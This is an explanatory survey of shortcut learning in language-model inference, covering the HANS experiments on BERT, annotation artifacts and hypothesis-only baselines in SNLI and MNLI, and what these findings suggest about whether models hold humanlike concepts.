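# Shortcuts in language models' inference and what they show about humanlike concepts

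## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as holding a concept

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and then produce or classify text. Researchers often test what a model has learned by showing it two sentences and asking whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". A reader can tell because "was" and "by" mark the doctor as the one who received the money. A shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows because all its words appear in the first, which is wrong for this pair. If the second sentence is changed to "The actor paid the doctor", the shortcut gives the right answer, but still without working out who paid whom.

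The pair comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studies natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Neutral and contradiction can be hard to tell apart. Strictly, this pair is neutral, because the doctor might have paid the actor as well, but most readers would assume otherwise and call it a contradiction. For pairs like this, McCoy and colleagues merged the two labels into "non-entailment".

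Much of the research uses one dataset, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 sentence pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government documents. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four more workers labeled each pair in the development and test sets, and a majority vote decided the final label. Individual labels matched the majority 88.7% of the time.

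A pretrained model can be fine-tuned or prompted to judge such a pair. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that in pretraining, a network adjusts its numerical weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the labelled pairs of MNLI. Prompting changes no weights. The user writes out the question, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. A fine-tuned model can therefore pick up a regularity from the same dataset that is used to test it, whereas a model that has never trained on that dataset must have learned its shortcuts elsewhere.

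### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut. Every trained network implements a decision rule, which maps inputs to answers. Only some possible rules fit the training examples. Fewer also work on new examples from the same source, called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and fewer still work on out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on i.i.d. examples but fails on out-of-distribution examples where the rule people intended would have worked.

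In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network had no way to work out from the training pictures which rule the researchers wanted. People go by shape, but the network went by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout and no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects around.

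Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which rule somebody intended, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that this is subjective. The intended rule is clearer for sentences than for stars and moons, because competent speakers agree on who paid whom. In inference tasks, a shortcut is a rule that uses a surface regularity, works on common cases and fails when the regularity doesn't match the meaning. The shortcut gives the right answer on shortcut-consistent test items and the wrong answer on shortcut-inconsistent ones.

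### The marks of a humanlike concept

Philosophers have no agreed account of what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by looking at what concepts do. Whoever has a concept can tell what falls under it and can use it on new problems. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1998 into tests that a program can run.

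A model's answers should not change when only irrelevant details do. If it understands who paid whom in a sentence, it should still identify them correctly when "doctor" is replaced with "lawyer." Its answers should also change when the meaning changes, even if the wording barely does. Lovering and Pavlick tested this with images. They generated scenes that differed in only one property, such as the shape of the objects, so that only that property could explain a change of label.

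Concepts also combine. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", an ability that philosophers call systematicity. This requires "Jerry" to be the same item whether Jerry is the one loving or the one being loved. Lovering and Pavlick therefore required a detector for one component, trained on some combinations, to recognise that component in combinations it had not seen. They also required that deleting one component leave the others intact.

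The last kind of evidence is causal. Millière and Buckner separate two conditions for an internal state to represent something. It must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The researchers then erase the information and check whether the model still chooses the right verb. If agreement breaks down while other abilities hold, the model was relying on that information.

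Both negative and positive results on the causal test can mislead. The vision models that Lovering and Pavlick examined did well on everything except causality, which the two researchers left open. Their deletion method removed only what a linear classifier can read, and in the reported results only the most prominent part of that, so usable traces may have survived. The opposite problem appears in an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary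 strength.

Holding a concept can be a matter of degree. In Freiesleben's example, a child who adds positive numbers correctly but stumbles over negative ones has learned addition to a degree. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues for treating possession of a concept as a graded quantity, measured using information theory. Errors also don't always show that a concept is missing. When Lovering and Pavlick gave their image task to 150 people, the majority answer was correct only 63% of the time, largely because people's eyesight could not distinguish clean edges from fuzzy ones. Whether a model's failures can be excused in the same way depends on the distinction between competence (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and performance (what it does on a given occasion).

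### Three hypotheses

Suppose a model is found to match words. What else is inside it?

According to the replacement hypothesis, the model relies entirely on the shortcut and has nothing that deserves to be called a concept. It should therefore follow the shortcut on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and score far below chance on them rather than near it. No internal state should both distinguish payer from payee and affect the answer. Disabling the parts that match words should leave the model guessing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend something close to this hypothesis as a starting assumption, adapting a maxim of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against explaining animal behaviour by higher mental processes where lower ones would do. The maxim is sensible, but it only puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a model has a concept, and evidence from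 inside the network can meet that burden.

The coexistence hypothesis holds that a general concept and a shortcut are both present and compete for the output. Beckmann and Queloz defend a version of it. They argue that training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a large model can accumulate, so the model ends up with a "motley mix" of good and bad ones that run in parallel. For example, when a Claude model is given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes every sport, including football, while another responds to the name and promotes basketball. If concepts and shortcuts coexist, accuracy on shortcut-inconsistent items should be uneven and should shift with wording and context. The sharpest difference from replacement is that disabling the shortcut should make those items easier, because the concept no longer has to compete.

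Another possibility is that the concept itself is a large set of narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found no single procedure by which Llama3-8B, an open model, does calculations such as 226 − 68. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number, and many of them make the model slightly more likely to give answers that fit. The model reaches the correct answer because many of these small effects add up in its favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable pattern.

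On this view, no single part should be indispensable, and removing one should harm performance on some problems more than others. The arithmetic results fit this view. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums that matched the pattern, and by less on sums that did not. However, the sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons promoted the correct answer too weakly. This contradicts the natural prediction that the model errs where its rules don't cover a sum, which would mean fewer relevant neurons.

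Whether such a bag of rules amounts to a concept depends partly on how we define "concept." Nikankin and colleagues contrast it with a robust algorithm and judge that it falls short. But the criteria for having a concept concern what a system can do and what its internal states cause, and a rich enough set of rules might meet them. For example, Othello-GPT is a network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they alter that internal board, its moves change to match. Millière and Buckner cite it as compelling evidence for a simple kind of world model, but they also report later work showing that the same network uses many local, sometimes conflicting rules. The narrow-rules view becomes a form of replacement only if the rules fail to combine or to extend to new cases. For the doctor and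 the actor, that would mean the model has separate rules for passives, relative clauses and so on, but no general grasp of who did what.

### Why ordinary test scores cannot decide

A model of any of these types can get the same score. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a network on MNLI that represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Addition ignores order, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" have the same representation, and the network cannot distinguish payer from payee. It scored 64.8%, compared with 36.5% for always choosing the most frequent label. Their best network, which does use word order, scored 72.3%.

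Testing on unfamiliar genres did not reveal the shortcut. MNLI keeps five of its genres out of the training set, and the best network scored 72.1% on them, practically the same as on the genres it was trained on. Crowd workers had still written the hypotheses for the new genres under much the same instructions, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that this way of writing makes pairs like the doctor and the actor rare. They therefore built their own test set of such pairs, called HANS, and models with good MNLI scores did very badly on it.

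Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this difficulty in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and one interpretation, f₀, is correct. The interpretations people might hold form a small set H. Someone who thinks that haikus run 5-8-5 will get them all wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with f₀ on S agrees with it everywhere, and a good exam contains one. This guarantee covers only interpretations in H, so a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways outside H can answer every question in S correctly and still depart from f₀ elsewhere.

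To see how often this happens, the study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged just over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about whether an example fitted it, and failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. The logical point doesn't depend on these figures, which come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better. The study treats a correct definition as a sign of understanding because it assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. This overestimates people, since someone can know what a sonnet is and still struggle to write one.

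Harder tests remove some of the ambiguity. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, treat adequate but unstable performance as a distinct type of failure that appears only when testers vary the question. But when a model answers wrongly on an item where the shortcut fails, it may have the shortcut in place of the concept, or it may have the concept and have followed the shortcut that time. To tell these apart, researchers must intervene on the network or show that the model succeeds once the obstacle to using the concept is removed.

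### Why it matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Some of the optimism in that field rests on the idea that a model trained on human writing acquires human concepts, including harm and honesty, because it could not predict the writing well without them. Developers would then only have to direct the model towards a concept it already has, which is easier than spelling the concept out. Freiesleben finds a similar argument across machine learning, that networks must have developed human concepts because they now do tasks for which people use those concepts. In support of this idea, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes representations in language models that combine the definitional structure of human concepts with their graded character. Critics reply that training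 rewards whatever predicts well, which often includes shortcuts. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the belief that networks accidentally learn human concepts among the misconceptions of its field, citing shortcuts and adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network through changes too small for people to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the region of inputs a network assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the human concept, even in the most robust networks, and *Concept Alignment* (2024) cautions that similar internal geometry does not guarantee humanlike use. Much of this counterevidence comes from image classifiers, which learn from labels and not from prose, so it applies only in part to language models. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human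 concepts and some that no human has. That mixture would be a problem for the optimistic plan, because if a model's concept of "honest" is partly a shortcut for text that sounds sincere, the model will behave well in ordinary conversation and go wrong on a fluent, sincere-sounding falsehood.

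## Judging by shared words: the HANS experiments

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MNLI judge a pair of sentences by the words they share. The first results date from 2019, when BERT, a pretrained network from Google, was among the strongest models available. BERT is tiny by present standards, but the results started an argument that still matters for newer models, about whether a model that ignores grammar lacks knowledge of it or has that knowledge and doesn't use it.

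### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues call the shortcuts heuristics, and they tested for three of them.

Under the lexical overlap heuristic, the word-matching shortcut that fails in the doctor and actor example, a model answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The subsequence heuristic is stricter and requires the hypothesis to appear in the premise as an unbroken run of words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", but the subject of "danced" is the doctor. The constituent heuristic also requires the run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but doesn't entail that the artist slept.

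The heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. A model that only checks for shared words will therefore get all three examples wrong, while a model that checks for constituents will get only the sleeping artist example wrong.

### Why training on MNLI favours them

In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The answer is entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in only 261, so the overlap rule is right for 89% of these pairs. The counts for the subsequence rule are 1,274 to 72, and for the constituent rule 1,004 to 58, so each is right for about 95% of the pairs it applies to.

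Even the 261 exceptions give little reason to drop the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get these right by adding another shortcut, answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis lacks the premise's "not". That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000. Some of them are what a learner would need to drop the rule. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

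Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that the imbalance arose because crowd workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they had to write a sentence that followed from it. If so, other crowdsourced inference datasets will have the same imbalance.

### The test and the 2019 results

HANS consists of 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, so half of the items are shortcut-inconsistent. The items for a broad heuristic exclude any that a narrower heuristic would cover.

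McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without using the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the test requires. A model that had seen "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man" might misread "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" for lack of relevant examples.

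They chose four models that represent sentences in different ways and trained them on MNLI. The last three columns of the table show accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on these items.

| Model | Form in which it takes in a sentence | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Words without their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
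| ESIM | Words in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | A parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Words with their positions, after pretraining | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models scored at least 93% on shortcut-consistent items, as the replacement hypothesis predicts. However, every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, artificial sentence would get the same scores as one that checked for overlap. The models' accuracy on MNLI shows that they don't answer "entailment" to all sentences, but HANS has no low-overlap items to test whether they do so for short, artificial ones.

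BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where it had to recognize that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on swaps of subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and on passives like the one about the doctor and the actor. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced", which is just as uncertain. It had apparently learned something about the words right after "if" without learning what a conditional means.

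The basic result has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three categories where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Small recent models can also score poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, when prompted, scored 52.3% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

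People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for workers from the same pool on MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. The 76% may overestimate how well crowd workers do in general, since McCoy and colleagues had already excluded 105 others who missed at least one simple control question. The workers were right on 75% of the items where the hypothesis followed and 77% of those where it didn't, whereas someone judging by overlap would do well on the former and badly on the latter. So the heuristics probably don't explain most of the human errors, although workers may still have had trouble with particular constructions that these averages don't show. People do misread some garden-path sentences (ones that lead readers to a wrong first reading) in the way the subsequence rule would predict.

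### Whether BERT had the grammar

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training set more than the network. To see that "The doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", a model has to distinguish subject from object, and there was good evidence that BERT could. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) hid the verb in each test sentence and compared the scores that BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. Between the subject and the verb were one to four nouns that differed in number from the subject. The version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues used chose the right form 96–97% of the time. It was still right 83% of the time when random words replaced the meaningful ones, leaving sentences that were grammatical but nonsensical.

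McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning on MNLI was unlikely to have erased this ability, because fine-tuning involves far less text than pretraining. They concluded that BERT most likely still had the information about subjects and objects, and that the MNLI examples had not shown how that information bears on inference.

The argument had two weaknesses. Goldberg tested BERT before fine-tuning, and choosing between "is" and "are" is not the same as working out who did what to whom. Later studies partly addressed both. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning on MNLI. Accuracy at recovering semantic roles (who did what to whom) fell by only 0.36 points from 92.87, and accuracy at recovering grammatical dependencies, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, fell by 0.51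 from 95.45.

A probe could label "chef" as the subject of "chopped" from the words alone, because chefs usually chop and onions don't. To test for this, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, swapped the nouns in sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" to make "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's later layers, their probe still distinguished subject from object with high accuracy in both versions. Since both versions contain the same words, the probe must have relied on an effect of word order.

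Together with the 0% score on swaps, these findings suggest that the fine-tuned classifier answered by word overlap and didn't use the role information that the layers beneath it still carried. Overlap would then have replaced roles in BERT's decisions on these items, but not everywhere in the network.

### One hundred copies of BERT

All of BERT's 2019 figures came from one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data, starting from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

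The copies scored almost identically on MNLI, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On overlap items where the shortcut fails, they ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. Their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, so the original 0% was partly bad luck. But no copy scored above 4% on passives.

All 100 copies began with the same pretrained knowledge. If some could reject swapped sentences, a failure to learn the difference between subject and object in pretraining can't explain why the others didn't. This is some of the best evidence that BERT represented that difference but didn't use it. Even the best copy was barely above chance on the category as a whole, so the result doesn't show that any copy had mastered the task.

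Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network good and bad copies begin to differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the overlap items and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining a good copy to a bad one had almost no effect on MNLI accuracy when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. Joins after that point reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two copies from the same group still had almost no effect. The copies seem to share most of their processing and differ in how their final layers use the result.

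The better copies relied on a different shortcut. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the weights of pairs of copies, using θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B for values of α between 0 and 1. Every blend worked about as well as the originals if the two copies had generalized in the same way, but the error rose in between if they had not. The copies fell into two clusters on this measure. Those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to syntax and did better on overlap items, but they tended to do worse on constituent items. They matched clauses instead of words, which requires some grammar but still gives the wrong answer in the example of the sleeping artist.

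Chance in pretraining also affects the results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared fine-tuned models' answers on the shortcut-inconsistent half of HANS. Two models agreed on 88.3% of items if they came from the same pretraining run and 81.9% if they came from different runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the choice among seven pretraining runs accounted for 89.9% of the variation in how well models generalized after fine-tuning. That share is probably inflated because the researchers picked the seven runs to span the range from poor to excellent.

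### What retraining changed

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses the useful information it already has depends on how easily it can extract the right feature compared with the shortcut. They measured difficulty by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations, so an easy feature has a low MDL. If s is the shortcut feature and t is the feature that determines the answer, the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is high when t is comparatively easy to extract.

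They then fine-tuned models on 20 artificial grammar tasks, varying the share of training examples in which s appeared without t. The lower the ratio, the more of these counterexamples a model needed before it relied on t. For BERT, the rank correlation between the two was −0.82. The tasks tested grammaticality rather than inference, and Lovering and colleagues did not establish that extractability causes the difference. But their account is a good fit for MNLI, where shared words are easy to detect, roles are harder to detect, and counterexamples are scarce.

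On this account, more counterexamples should help, and they did. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% in every HANS category without losing accuracy on MNLI. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the overlap items where the shortcut fails, as one would expect of a model that doesn't use word order.

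A model could achieve this by memorizing 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy on some of the constructions left out, after training on MNLI alone and after retraining.

| Construction missing from the added data | Items where the hypothesis follows | Items where it doesn't |
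|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager") | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Adverbs ("certainly", "probably") | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clauses after verbs ("remembered that", "said that") | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clauses after "because" or "unless" | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
| Passives | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

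BERT showed real transfer on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs, because it became good at rejecting the wrong hypotheses and kept accepting the right ones. Its perfect score on "unless" is misleading, since it rejected nearly everything of that form, including 97% of the "because" items, which it should have accepted.

BERT did worst on passives. The two passive templates were left out in separate experiments, so BERT always trained on one of them. When the only passives in the added data were ones where the hypothesis didn't follow, BERT rejected all the passives where it did, although it had accepted them before. When the only passives were ones where the hypothesis followed, BERT accepted all the passives where it didn't. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, giving every passive the same answer.

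Min and colleagues used much smaller additions to separate two explanations. One is that BERT has the grammar but hasn't connected it to inference, in which case a few examples of one construction should improve many others. The other is that it lacks the grammar and will have to learn each construction from scratch. They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, so that the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with a hypothesis that doesn't follow, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." With 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps reached 100%. With 1,215, its average accuracy on all the overlap items where the shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses, although the added pairs illustrated only the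 swap. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

This favours the missed connection explanation for most constructions. Accuracy on passives again barely improved, reaching 13%, and Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a strong representation of them.

A model could produce much of the same pattern by learning only to reject hypotheses that change the order of the shared words. This rule would correctly reject the wrong hypotheses among the overlap items, except for passives. It would still accept "The senators helped the managers" after "The senators were helped by the managers", because the shared words stay in order. But the rule can't explain why accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order also stays the same. For passives,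 BERT may have lacked a representation of the construction, or it may have had one but relied on word order instead.

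## Cue words that give away the answer in inference datasets

In the most widely used inference datasets, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to write differently for each label. This shortcut differs from word matching, which still requires comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues called these regularities annotation artifacts. They studied MNLI and its predecessor, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs with photo captions as premises. For the SNLI caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a crowd worker who had to write a false hypothesis wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation is about the quickest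 way to contradict a caption, and so many workers used it that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

The other labels have their own cues. For entailment, where the hypothesis had to follow from the premise, workers replaced "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral, where it only had to be possible, they added a cause or a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family". SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment derived "There are animals outdoors" from a sentence about two dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The sample contradiction contained no negation, so workers seem to have thought of using negation themselves.

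To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ]

A word is a cue for a label if it occurs with that label more often than it would if the two were unrelated. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) looked for cues by calculating the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, every time in a contradiction. For "sleeping", the share in contradictions was 88%. Most of the captions used as premises describe people doing something, so the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person was sleeping.

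Few of these words are common. In MNLI, none of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in more than 7.6% of contradictions. To do well, a classifier therefore has to combine many cues, including some that aren't words, such as the length of the hypothesis. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words and punctuation marks combined are neutral.

### The hypothesis-only test

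Both groups measured the combined strength of the cues by training a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and comparing its accuracy with that of always choosing the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for the most frequent label. On MNLI it got 53.9% right for genres that were in the training data and 52.3% for genres that weren't, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network, which got 69.0% right on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

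A high score can come from background knowledge instead of an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested a network on ten datasets without giving it the premises, and on six it did better than always guessing the most frequent label. One of the six asks whether someone or something in a sentence has a certain property. Background knowledge about experts and campaigns, which people also have, is enough to judge that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The network scored 86.6% on this dataset, above the best published system that did read the premises. In another dataset the clue was bad grammar, because a program had made many of the false hypotheses by inserting unsuitable words.

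The hypothesis-only test measures how much a dataset gives away. To find out whether models that read both sentences use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that these models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports some reliance, but a model that always answered as fastText did would have scored zero on the hard items, so the best model must have used something else on most of them.

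Removing the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing cues across the labels instead.

### Balancing "not" across the answers

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, looked for such cues in a different task. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system must pick the assumption that connects them. For the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", the right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task.

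Niven and Kao defined three quantities for a cue word k. Its applicability α_k is the number of items in which k appears in only one of the two options. Its productivity π_k is the share of those items in which the option containing k is correct. Its coverage ξ_k = α_k/n is the share of all n items to which the cue applies. With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. The cue "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. BERT trained on the options alone, without the claim or reason, still scored 71% in its best run.

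They then made the cues useless by adding a copy of every test item with the claim's meaning reversed, so that the other option became correct. A system that looks only at the options will choose the same one both times and be right only once. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced set, and its best run reached 53%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test does show that BERT's choices hardly depended on the claim in the right way. But BERT must have relied mostly on cues other than "not", because the option with "not" was correct only 52% of the time in the original test set. BERT also had only 1,210 training items, and failed to learn even those in 5 of 20 runs. The result only shows what BERT learned from that small set. Better examples might have brought out more ability, as a few hundred swapped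 sentences did on HANS.

### Hypotheses written to fool a model

Another remedy is to test hypotheses against a model as people write them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis with that label that a model would get wrong. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people checked the successful attempts. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on data that included the earlier rounds, and workers then had to fool that model. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds, and its test sets contain only items that fooled that round's model.

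A model trained on SNLI and MNLI with only the hypotheses as input scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI. On the three rounds of ANLI it scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ANLI's test sets include only items that a model had answered incorrectly, which helps explain the low scores. If a familiar cue had given the right label, that model would probably have answered correctly.

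MNLI's cues don't work on ANLI, but ANLI has cues of its own. When Nie and colleagues included ANLI's hypotheses in the training data, the hypothesis-only model's scores rose to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. A model that also read the passages scored 73.8% on the first round but only 48.9% and 44.4% on the other two, so the passages added less than three points on those two rounds.

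Dataset builders still check for cues in this way, though not always as strictly. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two current models scored between 21% and 29% when given only the hypotheses, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A model has to be trained on a dataset's labeled hypotheses to learn which words go with which label, so a low score from a general-purpose model is weaker evidence that the dataset is free of cues than a low score from a classifier trained on it.

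### Deleting the nouns

Most of these results come from models trained on the dataset they were tested on. Prompted language models usually haven't been, so they might not have learned that "not" tends to go with the contradiction label in MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight prompted models, along with older networks fine-tuned for the task. They altered the test items, for example by deleting every noun or shuffling the words, and measured how much of their accuracy the models kept.

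Without its nouns, the sentence about the bamboo seller becomes "A is not taking for any of her". A reader can no longer tell what the sentence is about, but it still contains "not".

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of what survives, because models differ in how well they do on intact items and because guessing already gets a third of the items right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

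R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

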